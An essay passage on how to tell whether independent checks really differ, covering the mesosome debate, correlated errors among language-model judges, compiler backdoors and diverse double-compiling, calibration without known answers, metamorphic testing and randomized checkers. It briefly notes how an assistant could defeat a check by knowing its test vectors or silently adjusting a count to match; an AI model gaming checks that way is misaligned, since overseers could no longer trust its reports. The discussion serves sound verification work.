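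We also need some theory to know that two methods are different. Optics and electron physics serve this purpose well for microscopes. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that evidence from several methods often conflicts, and that when it agrees, it is hard to judge whether the methods are independent. DNA sequencing seems to escape this objection, but the mesosome is a much harder case.

### The mesosome

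The mesosome was a bag-shaped fold of membrane that appeared inside bacteria in electron microscope images. George Chapman and James Hillier first saw it in 1953, and from about 1960 biologists generally took it for a real part of the cell. They suggested that it helped build the cell wall, copy the chromosome or release energy.

Mesosomes, which appeared as folds in the bacterial cell membrane, were too small to see with a light microscope, so all the pictures came from electron microscopes. These work in a vacuum, so microscopists had to preserve the cells first, usually with a chemical fixative, osmium tetroxide. They tried various preparations over about 15 years, and mesosomes kept turning up. In the late 1970s, evidence accumulated that the fixative created the folds by damaging the membrane. Cells prepared without a fixative did not have them. By the late 1980s, after improvements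 in rapid freezing, most microbiologists had concluded that living bacteria contain no mesosomes, though a few still think the evidence is inconclusive.

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen concluded in 1993 that what philosophers call robustness, agreement among different methods, had failed. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, summarises his argument: microscopists had treated agreement among many preparations as support for mesosomes, but the preparations turned out to have caused them. Rasmussen also thought the circular reasoning was as obvious here as in the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves. Culp drew the opposite lesson. According to Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, she held that experimenters refuted the mesosome, or could have, by comparing independent techniques.

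Much of this disagreement comes from how one counts methods. If each new recipe for preparing cells counts as a method, agreement between methods misled biologists for years. If a method counts as different only when it avoids chemical fixatives, the agreement broke down once microscopists used such methods, as Culp's view predicts. Culp seems right about what independence requires, but Rasmussen can fairly reply that nobody in 1965 knew which differences would matter. The recipes plainly differed, and it took years of work to establish that the fixative had caused the error.

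Hudson rejects Culp's account and doubts that robustness matters much. He thinks microbiologists relied on what he calls reliable process reasoning, trusting a result because they had grounds to think the process behind it was reliable. If so, good evidence about one method supports a result better than agreement among several doubtful ones. The two views are easier to combine than Hudson suggests, because knowing why one process is reliable also helps us judge whether another could fail in the same way.

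### What a second pass is worth

In the previous section's example, one check passed 760 of 800 right answers and 60 of 200 wrong ones, so about 93% of the answers that passed were right.

Suppose we add a second check with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 30% miss rate, and accept an answer only if both checks pass it. If their errors are independent, the second check passes 95% of the 760 right answers, or 722, and 30% of the 60 wrong ones, or 18. About 98% of the accepted answers are then right.

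But suppose the second check passes 80% of the wrong answers that the first one passed. Then 48 wrong answers remain, and only about 94% of the accepted answers are right. The second check can still have a miss rate of 30% overall, if it also misses 12 of the 140 wrong answers that the first check caught. Calibrating the two checks separately would therefore give identical results in both cases. The formula is

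P(right | both pass) = *r*(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) / [*r*(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) + (1 − *r*)*m*₁*m*₂]

where the letters mean what they did for a single check, except that *m*₂ is the second check's miss rate on only those wrong answers that the first check passed. The formula assumes that the false alarms are independent.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also passes | Wrong answers accepted | Right among accepted answers |
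|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 18 | 97.6% |
| 50% | 30 | 96.0% |
| 80% | 48 | 93.8% |
| 95% | 57 | 92.7% |
| 100% | 60 | 92.3% |

With one check the figure is 92.7%, so the second check makes things slightly worse in the last row, where it rejects 38 right answers and catches no wrong ones. Even in the 80% row, it rejects 38 right answers to catch 12 wrong ones.

### How often different models make the same mistake

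People often use a language model from another company as the second check, hoping its errors will be more independent than those of a copy of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

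Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Company names are a poor guide to which models share errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

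Some of this agreement has innocent causes. A wrong option may be tempting to any model, which a baseline of random choice ignores, and the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Those cases were exceptional, though, and most of the key's answers were correct.

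Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

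A common way to express this is the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli counted the majority votes of 100 people as the right answers, and people disagree on many of the questions, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Still, the panel's unanimous verdicts were right much more often than its verdicts in general.

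*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. Its judges had to pick the better of two responses, and the table gives results for the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Independent judges it is worth | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
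| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each was wrong about 8% of the time, so when one was wrong, the chance that another was wrong too was roughly 60%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

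Adding the weaker models brought in more independent evidence, but the majority vote of all eleven was less accurate than that of the three strong ones, because the weak models make many mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues warn against using the number of independent judges to predict how accurate a vote will be. They also found that changing the prompt style did not affect how strongly errors were correlated on this data. The same model, trained again from a different random starting point, made many of the same errors.

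*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, had confidently gotten wrong. The language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. One explanation the paper considers is that the criterion's wording clearly pointed to one answer while the human label was based on something else. Any judge that followed the wording would then make the same error, regardless of how it was built.

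If models have to serve as judges, it helps to know which pairs share the fewest errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text written by 38 models. They compressed two models' responses together. If the joint file is hardly larger than one response alone, the two share many patterns. After correcting for which characters each model uses, they found that pairs with less similar patterns made fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. An index of shared errors, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The relationship is weak, and comparing how close two models' answers were in meaning did not help predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel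 more accurate.

### Four models and a list of rules

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) studied agreement on whether a program can check a rule at all, a decision that comes before any checking. A few lines of code can settle whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement. An AI agent working in a bank has to sort every condition of every rule into one of these two groups. If it wrongly treats a matter of judgement as checkable, code will approve actions that nobody has assessed.

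Four models from three companies (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) sorted the conditions separately. They agreed almost perfectly on easy ones. They disagreed widely on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, with some labeling too few conditions checkable and others too many. GPT-4o labeled 41 checkable and Llama labeled 145. All four labeled the same 33 checkable, and 32 of those (97%) were. The unanimous labels were this precise mainly because GPT-4o labeled so few conditions checkable, and they covered only about a fifth of the checkable conditions.

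On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, the models all erred toward calling conditions checkable. They agreed that 41 were checkable, but only 34 of those (83%) were. Accepting every condition without asking any model would have been right 67% of the time.

The models' mistakes were far from independent. Of these 73 conditions, 24 needed judgement. GPT-4o wrongly called 71% of those 24 checkable, Sonnet 62%, Llama 46% and Opus 29%. If the mistakes had been independent, all four models would have been wrong together on one or two of the 24, but they were wrong together on seven. Opus, the most cautious model here, was wrong only on those seven, so the other three caught none of its mistakes.

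Rhodes attributes this to the wording of the agent's rules. One rule forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. This sounds like something a program could check by looking up the field, but the agent fills in that field, so the lookup would only show what the agent recorded.

Rhodes first tried to remove such mistakes with a reference judge, another language model. For each of 173 conditions from the AI Act, a model wrote a check, and Rhodes compared the check's verdicts with the judge's on sample cases. Checks that agreed with the judge more often on the first cases also agreed more often on new ones, and the rate rose from 30% in the lowest group of conditions to 77% in the highest. But the share of truly checkable conditions did not rise with it, and instead went up and down between 56% and 79% from group to group. The comparison measured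 whether a check could reproduce the judge's verdicts, and the judge could be wrong in the same way as the four models.

Perfect agreement between check and judge in the first cases was a weaker sign that a condition was truly checkable than it first appeared. Of the 43 conditions with perfect agreement, 79% were checkable, but on 16 of them the judge gave the same verdict every time, so agreeing with it was easy. Among the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdict varied.

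Rhodes's second attempt relied on changing the data, which is close to Hacking's advice to intervene on the thing under the microscope. The test accepted a check for one of the credit agent's conditions only if the check read fields that the agent could not write, changed its result when somebody changed one of those fields, and kept the same result when only the wording of the record changed. This test rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly accepted. Of the 20 conditions it accepted, 17 (85%) were right, compared with 34 of 41 (83%) for unanimity. It was slightly more precise but accepted half as many right conditions, and it missed Rhodes's target of beating unanimity's precision while avoiding about as many calls to a judge. On the half of the data that Rhodes had set aside, the two were nearly equal in precision, with 9 of 10 right for the test and 17 of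 19 for unanimity.

Intervening also can't show that a check covers the whole rule. One of the agent's rules had three clauses, and the check a model wrote for it covered one.

Rhodes also gave the models much more detailed instructions for sorting the conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, with worked examples. This led them to agree on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, but they were right on only 58% of these, against 89% of the conditions they had agreed on without the extra help. With eight different and equally correct examples, the figure was 76%. Anyone who sends the same careful instructions to several models should therefore expect some of their agreement to come from the instructions.

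These results have limits. A language model assigned the reference labels for the AI Act and FINRA conditions, and the four models tested are fairly old. The 97% and 83% figures are based on one mistake and seven mistakes, respectively. Compared with one person's hand sorting of 53 FINRA rules, all four models erred towards caution, so their errors did not balance out. A newer model that reasons before answering did worse than the other four on the agent's rules, but it was a small model.

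### Two lessons from software

Engineers hoped for this kind of independence long before language models existed. If several teams write the same program separately, a vote among the programs should hide any one team's mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs.

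Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Some inputs were harder than others, so programmers who had never met made mistakes on the same ones, though sometimes the mistakes were quite different.

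The extra programs were still worth building. A majority vote among three versions picked at random would have failed about 19 times less often than a single version, compared with several hundred times less often if the failures had been independent. Multiplying the separate failure rates would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

The other lesson concerns the compiler, which turns human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a corrupted compiler could put a backdoor into a login program. It could also recognise its own source code and reinsert the corruption whenever anyone compiled a clean copy, so reading the source code would not reveal the corruption and recompiling it would not remove it.

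David Wheeler worked out a test for this, which he called diverse double-compiling and published in 2005. It uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler whose machine code looks different but which should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

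If the suspect compiler came from the given source code and compiling gives the same output every time, the two compiled files should be identical. A hidden corruption shows up as a difference, unless the second compiler has the same corruption. The second compiler may be slow or have unrelated faults, and it need not be trustworthy in general.

Wheeler's test is convincing partly because the result is a long file that has to match exactly, like Hacking's dots, and partly because it needs only one kind of independence, which we can state in advance. The test would miss a bug or backdoor written openly into the source code, because both compilers work from the same source.

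### Getting checks that differ

An AI system's second check can also differ from the first in its data, its method or how it states the question. Each protects against a different kind of shared error.

A second source of data helps when the first may be wrong or incomplete. Two newspapers quoting the same press release count as one source. A payroll record and a printed holiday calendar are better, because different people made them for different purposes. Sometimes rereading the original source is enough. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes that every claim by an AI agent should carry the address of its source and a digital fingerprint of the source's text at the time. A simple program, with no language model, can then fetch the source and check a measurement or quotation against it. This catches an invented quotation but not a mistake in the source. Kadaboina also had several model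 reviewers judge programs for 100 coding problems, and their false-alarm rate differed by about 40 percentage points between two collections of problems. Part of the difference may come from poor reference solutions in one collection.

A different method protects against slips and faulty tools. A second script by the same assistant is a weak check because it will probably make the same assumptions. A tool that someone else wrote has its own conventions. For 2 March and 13 March 2026, the spreadsheet function NETWORKDAYS gives 10 because it counts both end dates. The function busday_count in NumPy, a widely used Python library, leaves out the last date and gives 9. Running both would have revealed what the user and the assistant were arguing about, which was whether to count the last date. The assistant would lose this benefit if it knew about the difference and added one without saying so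 to make the numbers match.

Restating the question independently matters most when the assistant has misunderstood the request. Whoever prepares the second check should work from the user's own words, not the assistant's summary, and should write down the question before seeing the answer. In the working-days case, one person might write "How many days of leave does she need?" and another "How many working days after the order does the delivery arrive?" Comparing the two questions reveals the misunderstanding before anyone counts the days. A person who knows what the answer is for can restate the question better than another model can.

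Whether a second check really differs from the first can be measured by testing it on known wrong answers that the first check passed. A trial on ordinary errors would consist mostly of ones the first check already catches. If the first check misses 30% of errors, 20 known errors supply only about six test cases. If the second check catches all six, its miss rate on such answers could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, about 97% of the answers that pass both checks would be right, provided the six are typical of the errors the first check misses in real use. If the second check catches only one or two of the six, a different kind of check would be a better use of effort.

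## Testing a check when no answers are known

Some questions have no cases with known answers. Someone may ask an assistant for a quantity that nobody has worked out, or one they have no source for. Physicists had this problem with gravitational waves in the 1970s. Four methods still give some information about a check, but each relies on an assumption instead of the known answers that calibration would use.

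| Method | What it assumes | What typically gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Compare instruments of one type with each other | A quantity has one value at a time | Errors common to the whole type |
| Test relations between answers | We know how the answers must be related | A wrong rule applied consistently |
| Use a checker with a proved error rate | The question has an exact statement | Mistakes in that statement |
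| Estimate error rates from patterns of agreement | The checks make their errors independently | Shared errors |

### Thermometers that disagree with their own type

A thermometer shows the height of a liquid, and we need a law to turn that height into a temperature. To test the law we need true temperatures, which only a thermometer could supply. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists dealt with this circle. Thermometers containing different liquids disagreed even when each was marked at the freezing and boiling points of water and the space between was divided evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50 °C, an alcohol one read 44 °C and a water one 26 °C, according to NYU lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*.

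In 1772 Jean-André De Luc of Geneva tried to find the best liquid for a thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Mercury came closest. For a mixture that should have been at 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton denied this, and nobody could settle the matter without a thermometer they already trusted.

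The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test in the 1840s. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. So he varied features that should not affect the reading. When his air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

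Regnault reached this verdict without knowing any true temperatures. He needed only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two values in the same situation. If two thermometers of one type disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they could both still be wrong. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct. The method would also have given no verdict if several types had each been consistent but disagreed with the others. One of Regnault's thermometers, which contained a different gas, differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 °C at about 320 °C.

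A developer can test an AI judge the same way, for instance by reordering its criteria and running it again on the same answers. If many verdicts change, the developer knows the judge is unreliable without knowing which answers were right. If none change, the judge may still have a fault that the order of the criteria doesn't affect. Similarly, testing only mercury thermometers made of the same glass would have revealed no problem.

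### Correcting a standard by using it

Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, although he had found that mercury thermometers disagreed with one another at high temperatures. He used it to measure the temperature of a little air in some thin tubes, which he needed for a small correction, and the air was at temperatures where mercury thermometers still agreed well. Chang thinks this seemingly circular step was legitimate, partly because Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

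Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, as in Boyd's account of provisional assumptions, and use what they learn with it to correct it. People first accepted liquids in tubes as indicators of warmth because the liquids rose when things felt hotter. The same tubes then showed that a cave is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels warmer in winter.

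NYU's slides describe a simple case based on one of Fahrenheit's experiments. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in was warmer or cooler than the mixture and shifted the result. To avoid this, the vessel should start at the mixture's temperature, which is what he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating.

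Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mixture would settle at 60 °C if the vessel had no effect, and that the vessel needs a quarter as much heat per degree as the fluids. If the vessel starts at 50 °C, the mixture settles at (4 × 60 + 50) / 5 = 58 °C. Starting the vessel at 58 °C gives 59.6 °C, and the next round gives 59.92 °C. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error. But with a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, the results would approach 62 °C just as smoothly, because repetition corrects the error due to the vessel but not the thermometer's.

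### Detectors that calibrate themselves

Rejmund and Lemasson (2026), in *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints*, did something similar with a particle detector. Their spectrometer, at the GANIL laboratory in Caen, identifies ions, which are atoms that have lost some of their electrons. It measures the ratio of an ion's mass to its charge. Finding the charge requires the ion's energy, which the spectrometer records in ten segments, each with an unknown conversion factor. These factors are usually found through special measurements and repeated corrections by experts.

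Rejmund and Lemasson used the fact that an ion's mass number, the count of its protons and neutrons, is a whole number. If the ratio of mass number to charge is 2.9 and the charge is 40, the mass number is 116. If the conversion factors are off and the charge comes out as 41, the calculated mass number is 118.9, which is impossible. Some ions don't reveal such an error. With a ratio of exactly 3, charges of 39 and 40 give 117 and 120, both whole numbers, so the method needs ions with many different ratios.

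Their program began with a rough guess of the average charge. It then adjusted the factors, assigned a provisional charge to each ion so that the masses came out close to whole numbers, and used those charges to adjust the factors again. After each of the eight rounds it reset everything it had estimated except the provisional charges, because early mistakes could otherwise reinforce themselves. With ten million ions this took about six minutes. Starting guesses of 36, 39 and 42 led to factors within 0.5% of one another.

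The charges were also nearly as sharp as those from an earlier neural network, with a typical deviation of 0.198 compared with 0.177. That network learned from labels that depended on approximate calibrations, so this comparison is weaker than a test on ions of known charge. Rejmund and Lemasson acknowledge that their method needs an informative constraint and may need a rough starting value, and that nobody yet knows enough about when such procedures converge.

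A constraint can correct only the errors that would violate it. *Physics-Informed Self-Supervised Learning for Joint Wire Calibration and Interaction Position Reconstruction* (2026) describes a detector that locates a particle by comparing the charge on neighbouring wires. The calibration relies on the particle's path being consistent across two detectors, and on the total charge being proportional to the energy that another instrument measures. The constant of proportionality is a free choice, because doubling every wire's reading would not change the calculated position. It would, however, change any absolute charge measured with the same wires.

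Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, grants that scientists cannot compare their readings with true values, and that consistency and precision are internal standards. He still thinks successful measurement tells us about the world, because procedures with different theoretical assumptions converge on the same precise number. For example, Jean Perrin's work on particles jiggling in a fluid and Robert Millikan's on charged oil drops gave similar values for the number of particles in a mole. This argument applies Hacking's argument about microscopes to numbers and, like Hacking's, works only if the procedures really differ.

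### Relations that must hold between answers

Regnault changed things that should not affect a reading. A tester can also make a change that should affect the answer in a known way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed this for programs whose output is hard to verify, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. If every road runs both ways, the shortest route from *x* to *y* is as long as the shortest route from *y* to *x*. If the program's route passes through *v*, the shortest distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the length of the whole route. A tester can check these relations, called metamorphic relations, without knowing any of the correct distances.

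The working-days count has a similar relation. If we split the period from Monday 2 March to Friday 13 March into 2 to 4 March and 5 to 13 March, the counts for the two parts should add up to the count for the whole period. The table shows this test applied to four counting rules.

| Rule the script follows | 2 to 13 March | 2 to 4 March | 5 to 13 March | Sum of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
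| Monday to Friday, both end dates included | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 | Pass |
| Monday to Saturday, both end dates included | 11 | 3 | 8 | 11 | Pass |
| Calendar days × 5/7, rounded | 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Fail |
| Monday to Friday, first date left out | 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Fail |

The test catches the rounded shortcut, which arrives at the user's number by accident, but misses the script that treats Saturday as a working day. Any script that decides separately whether each date counts, then adds up the ones that do, will pass because the two parts together contain exactly the same dates as the whole. It will pass even if every one of those decisions is wrong.

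The last row is a false alarm. The user's way of counting is sensible, but it satisfies a different relation, in which the second part starts on the day the first one ends. It gives 2 from 2 to 4 March and 7 from 4 to 13 March, which add up to the correct total of 9. Each convention passes its own relation and fails the other. An assistant that has already decided to count both end dates will write the relation that suits this decision, so a wrong convention passes the test if it is applied consistently. Counting from 2 March to 2 March does distinguish the conventions, since one gives 1 and the other 0, but the user has to say which is wanted.

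### What relations reveal about language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. A typical relation is that a model should give the same answer when the input is paraphrased. In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a sentence followed from a description of a man. It correctly answered that the description didn't settle the question, but when given a paraphrase, it answered that the sentence did follow.

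On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation they checked. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults in the model. Most of the rest were errors in the tests. For instance, a program meant to introduce a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Two answers can also differ in wording and both be acceptable.

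Cho and colleagues had answer keys for their questions, so we can compare the accuracy of all the original answers with the accuracy of those that satisfied the relation. Both were about 72% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 76% on questions about a text, and 82% in judging whether a review was positive. Satisfying the relation was therefore almost no evidence that the original answer was right. A model that gets a question wrong usually gets the reworded question wrong in the same way.

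The tests did find faults that the answer key alone would have missed. In about 11% of cases the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the answer to the changed question was wrong. Metamorphic testing is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know where a model is unstable, but passing the tests is a poor reason for a user to believe a particular answer.

In *From Untestable to Testable*, a short article for software engineers, Terragni (2026) recommends starting with five to ten relations chosen for the system being tested. Terragni expects fewer false alarms with program code because its outputs are easier to compare than prose. *LGMT* (2026) takes its relations from formal logic, so a model that accepts an inference in one form but rejects it in an equivalent form has made a reasoning error. Better relations reduce false alarms, but they do not reveal a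 mistake that a model makes in both forms.

### Checkers with a proved error rate

For some questions, mathematics can supply the miss rate. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the idea in the late 1980s. A program checker, in their sense, takes a question and a program that claims to answer it, and may put further questions to the program. It has to meet two conditions, where *k* is a number that the user chooses:

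1. If the program answers every question correctly, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
2. If the program's answer to this question is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

The second condition has to hold for every program, including one written to deceive the checker, so it does not matter whether the answer came from a careful engineer or a language model. Passing the check does not show that the whole program is correct, since a program with a bug can still answer this question correctly. Blum also wanted a checker to run faster than the program. This is partly for convenience, but it also keeps the checker from just repeating the calculation.

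The test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, is older than the definition and shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose an assistant multiplies *A* = [1 2; 3 4] by *B* = [2 0; 1 2], where a semicolon starts a new row, and reports *C* = [4 4; 10 9]. The correct product is [4 4; 10 8]. The test goes as follows:

1. After the assistant has given its answer, draw a vector *r* whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random.
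2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject the answer if the two results differ.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

Two of the four vectors expose the error. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, notes from a university course on randomised algorithms, prove that at least half of the vectors will expose an error in matrices of any size. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in column *j*. Once every entry of *r* except the *j*-th has been drawn, the error stays hidden only if the *j*-th entry takes the one value that makes the entry of *Dr* in the same row zero. At most one of the two values 0 and 1 can do this, so the chance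 that the error stays hidden is at most one half.

Ten independent trials therefore miss a wrong product with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The test never rejects a correct product. If 80% of the assistant's products were correct, fewer than 1 in 4,000 of those that pass would be wrong. The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one trial takes at most three million.

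The guarantee depends on the assistant not knowing the vectors beforehand. If it knew that *r* would always be (1, 0), it could fill the second column of *C* with anything. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so a program that rounds needs a tolerance, and the test can then miss small errors. The test also doesn't check whether *C* is the product the user wanted. The order of multiplication matters, and *BA* is [2 4; 7 10]. An assistant that used the wrong order in both its answer and the test would pass every trial.

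### Questions that admit such a checker

Exact rules determine the correct answer to a matrix product, and checking it takes less work than finding it. Factoring a number is similar, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Claims that something does not exist are often harder to check. For example, a program might claim that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, such claims can also be checked. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, scrambles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program's answer always matches the coin toss. If they are the same, the scrambled network gives no clue about which one was picked, so the program's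 answer matches the toss at most half the time, and ten rounds expose the false claim with probability at least 1,023 in 1,024.

Another approach is to have the program give evidence for its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that supply a certificate, which a simple checker or a person can verify. Suppose we want to know whether some people can be divided into two teams so that no two rivals are on the same team. If the program's answer is yes, the certificate is the two teams. If the answer is no, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, and with an odd number of people the first and last, who are also rivals, would be on the same team. A user who understands this can check the certificate and accept the answer without trusting the program.

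McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred algorithms that give a certificate with each answer. One finds shortest routes, which Chen and colleagues had used as an example of an output that is hard to check. Its certificate is the distance from the start to every other place. A checker goes through the roads once to confirm that no road gives a shorter way to any place than its listed distance, and that each listed distance equals the distance to another place plus the length of a road from there. Some problems still have no known certificate, and McConnell and colleagues describe finding one as an art that is still developing.

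No checker of this kind exists for whether a diagnosis is right, a summary is fair or a contract term is reasonable, because these questions can't be stated exactly. The working-days question can be, once somebody has fixed the convention. A list of the ten dates and the two that the script left out is then a certificate that anyone with a calendar can verify. A user who reads the list and placed an order on its first date, "Monday 2 March", will also see why the number is too high.

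### Error rates from patterns of agreement

The last method estimates the two error rates from the verdicts alone. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure for this in 1979, with the example of several anaesthetists who rate the same patients when nobody knows the correct ratings. It first treats the majority opinion on each patient as correct and calculates how often each doctor errs and in which direction. It then judges each patient again, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more reliable, and repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Rejmund and Lemasson point out that their own procedure resembles this family of methods, known as expectation-maximisation. Dawid and Skene's calculation assumes that the doctors err independently of one another, given the patient's true condition.

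In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed when two tests are enough to estimate error rates without known answers. Suppose two checks judge the same set of answers. The frequencies of the four possible outcomes (both pass, only the first passes, only the second passes, both reject) add up to one, so the set supplies three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the two error rates of each check and the share of answers that are right. A second set with a different share of right answers adds three more numbers and only one more unknown, provided the checks have the same error rates on both sets. Together, the two sets give six independent frequencies and six unknowns.

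An invented example has 1,000 answers to easy questions, 800 of them right, and 1,000 answers to hard questions, 400 of them right. Both checks have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. The first two columns of numbers show the expected results if the checks' errors are independent. In the last two, the second check passes 80% of the wrong answers that the first one passed, and everything else is the same.

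| Outcome | Easy, independent | Hard, independent | Easy, shared errors | Hard, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 740 | 415 | 770 | 505 |
| Only the first passes | 80 | 145 | 50 | 55 |
| Only the second passes | 80 | 145 | 50 | 55 |
| Both reject | 100 | 295 | 130 | 385 |

Somebody who sees only these counts can recover the error rates. To keep the algebra short, assume we know that the two checks are equally good. Let *a* be the share of right answers that a check passes and *m* its miss rate. If *P* is the share of a set that one check passes and *Q* the share that both pass, then independence implies

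*Q* = (*a* + *m*)*P* − *am*

for each set, however many of its answers are right. In the independent case, the easy questions give 0.740 = 0.82(*a* + *m*) − *am*, and the hard ones give 0.415 = 0.56(*a* + *m*) − *am*. Subtracting one from the other gives *a* + *m* = 1.25, and so *am* = 0.285. The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.95 and 0.30, which are the correct values. The equations don't say which is which, so we also have to assume that the checks pass more right answers than wrong ones.

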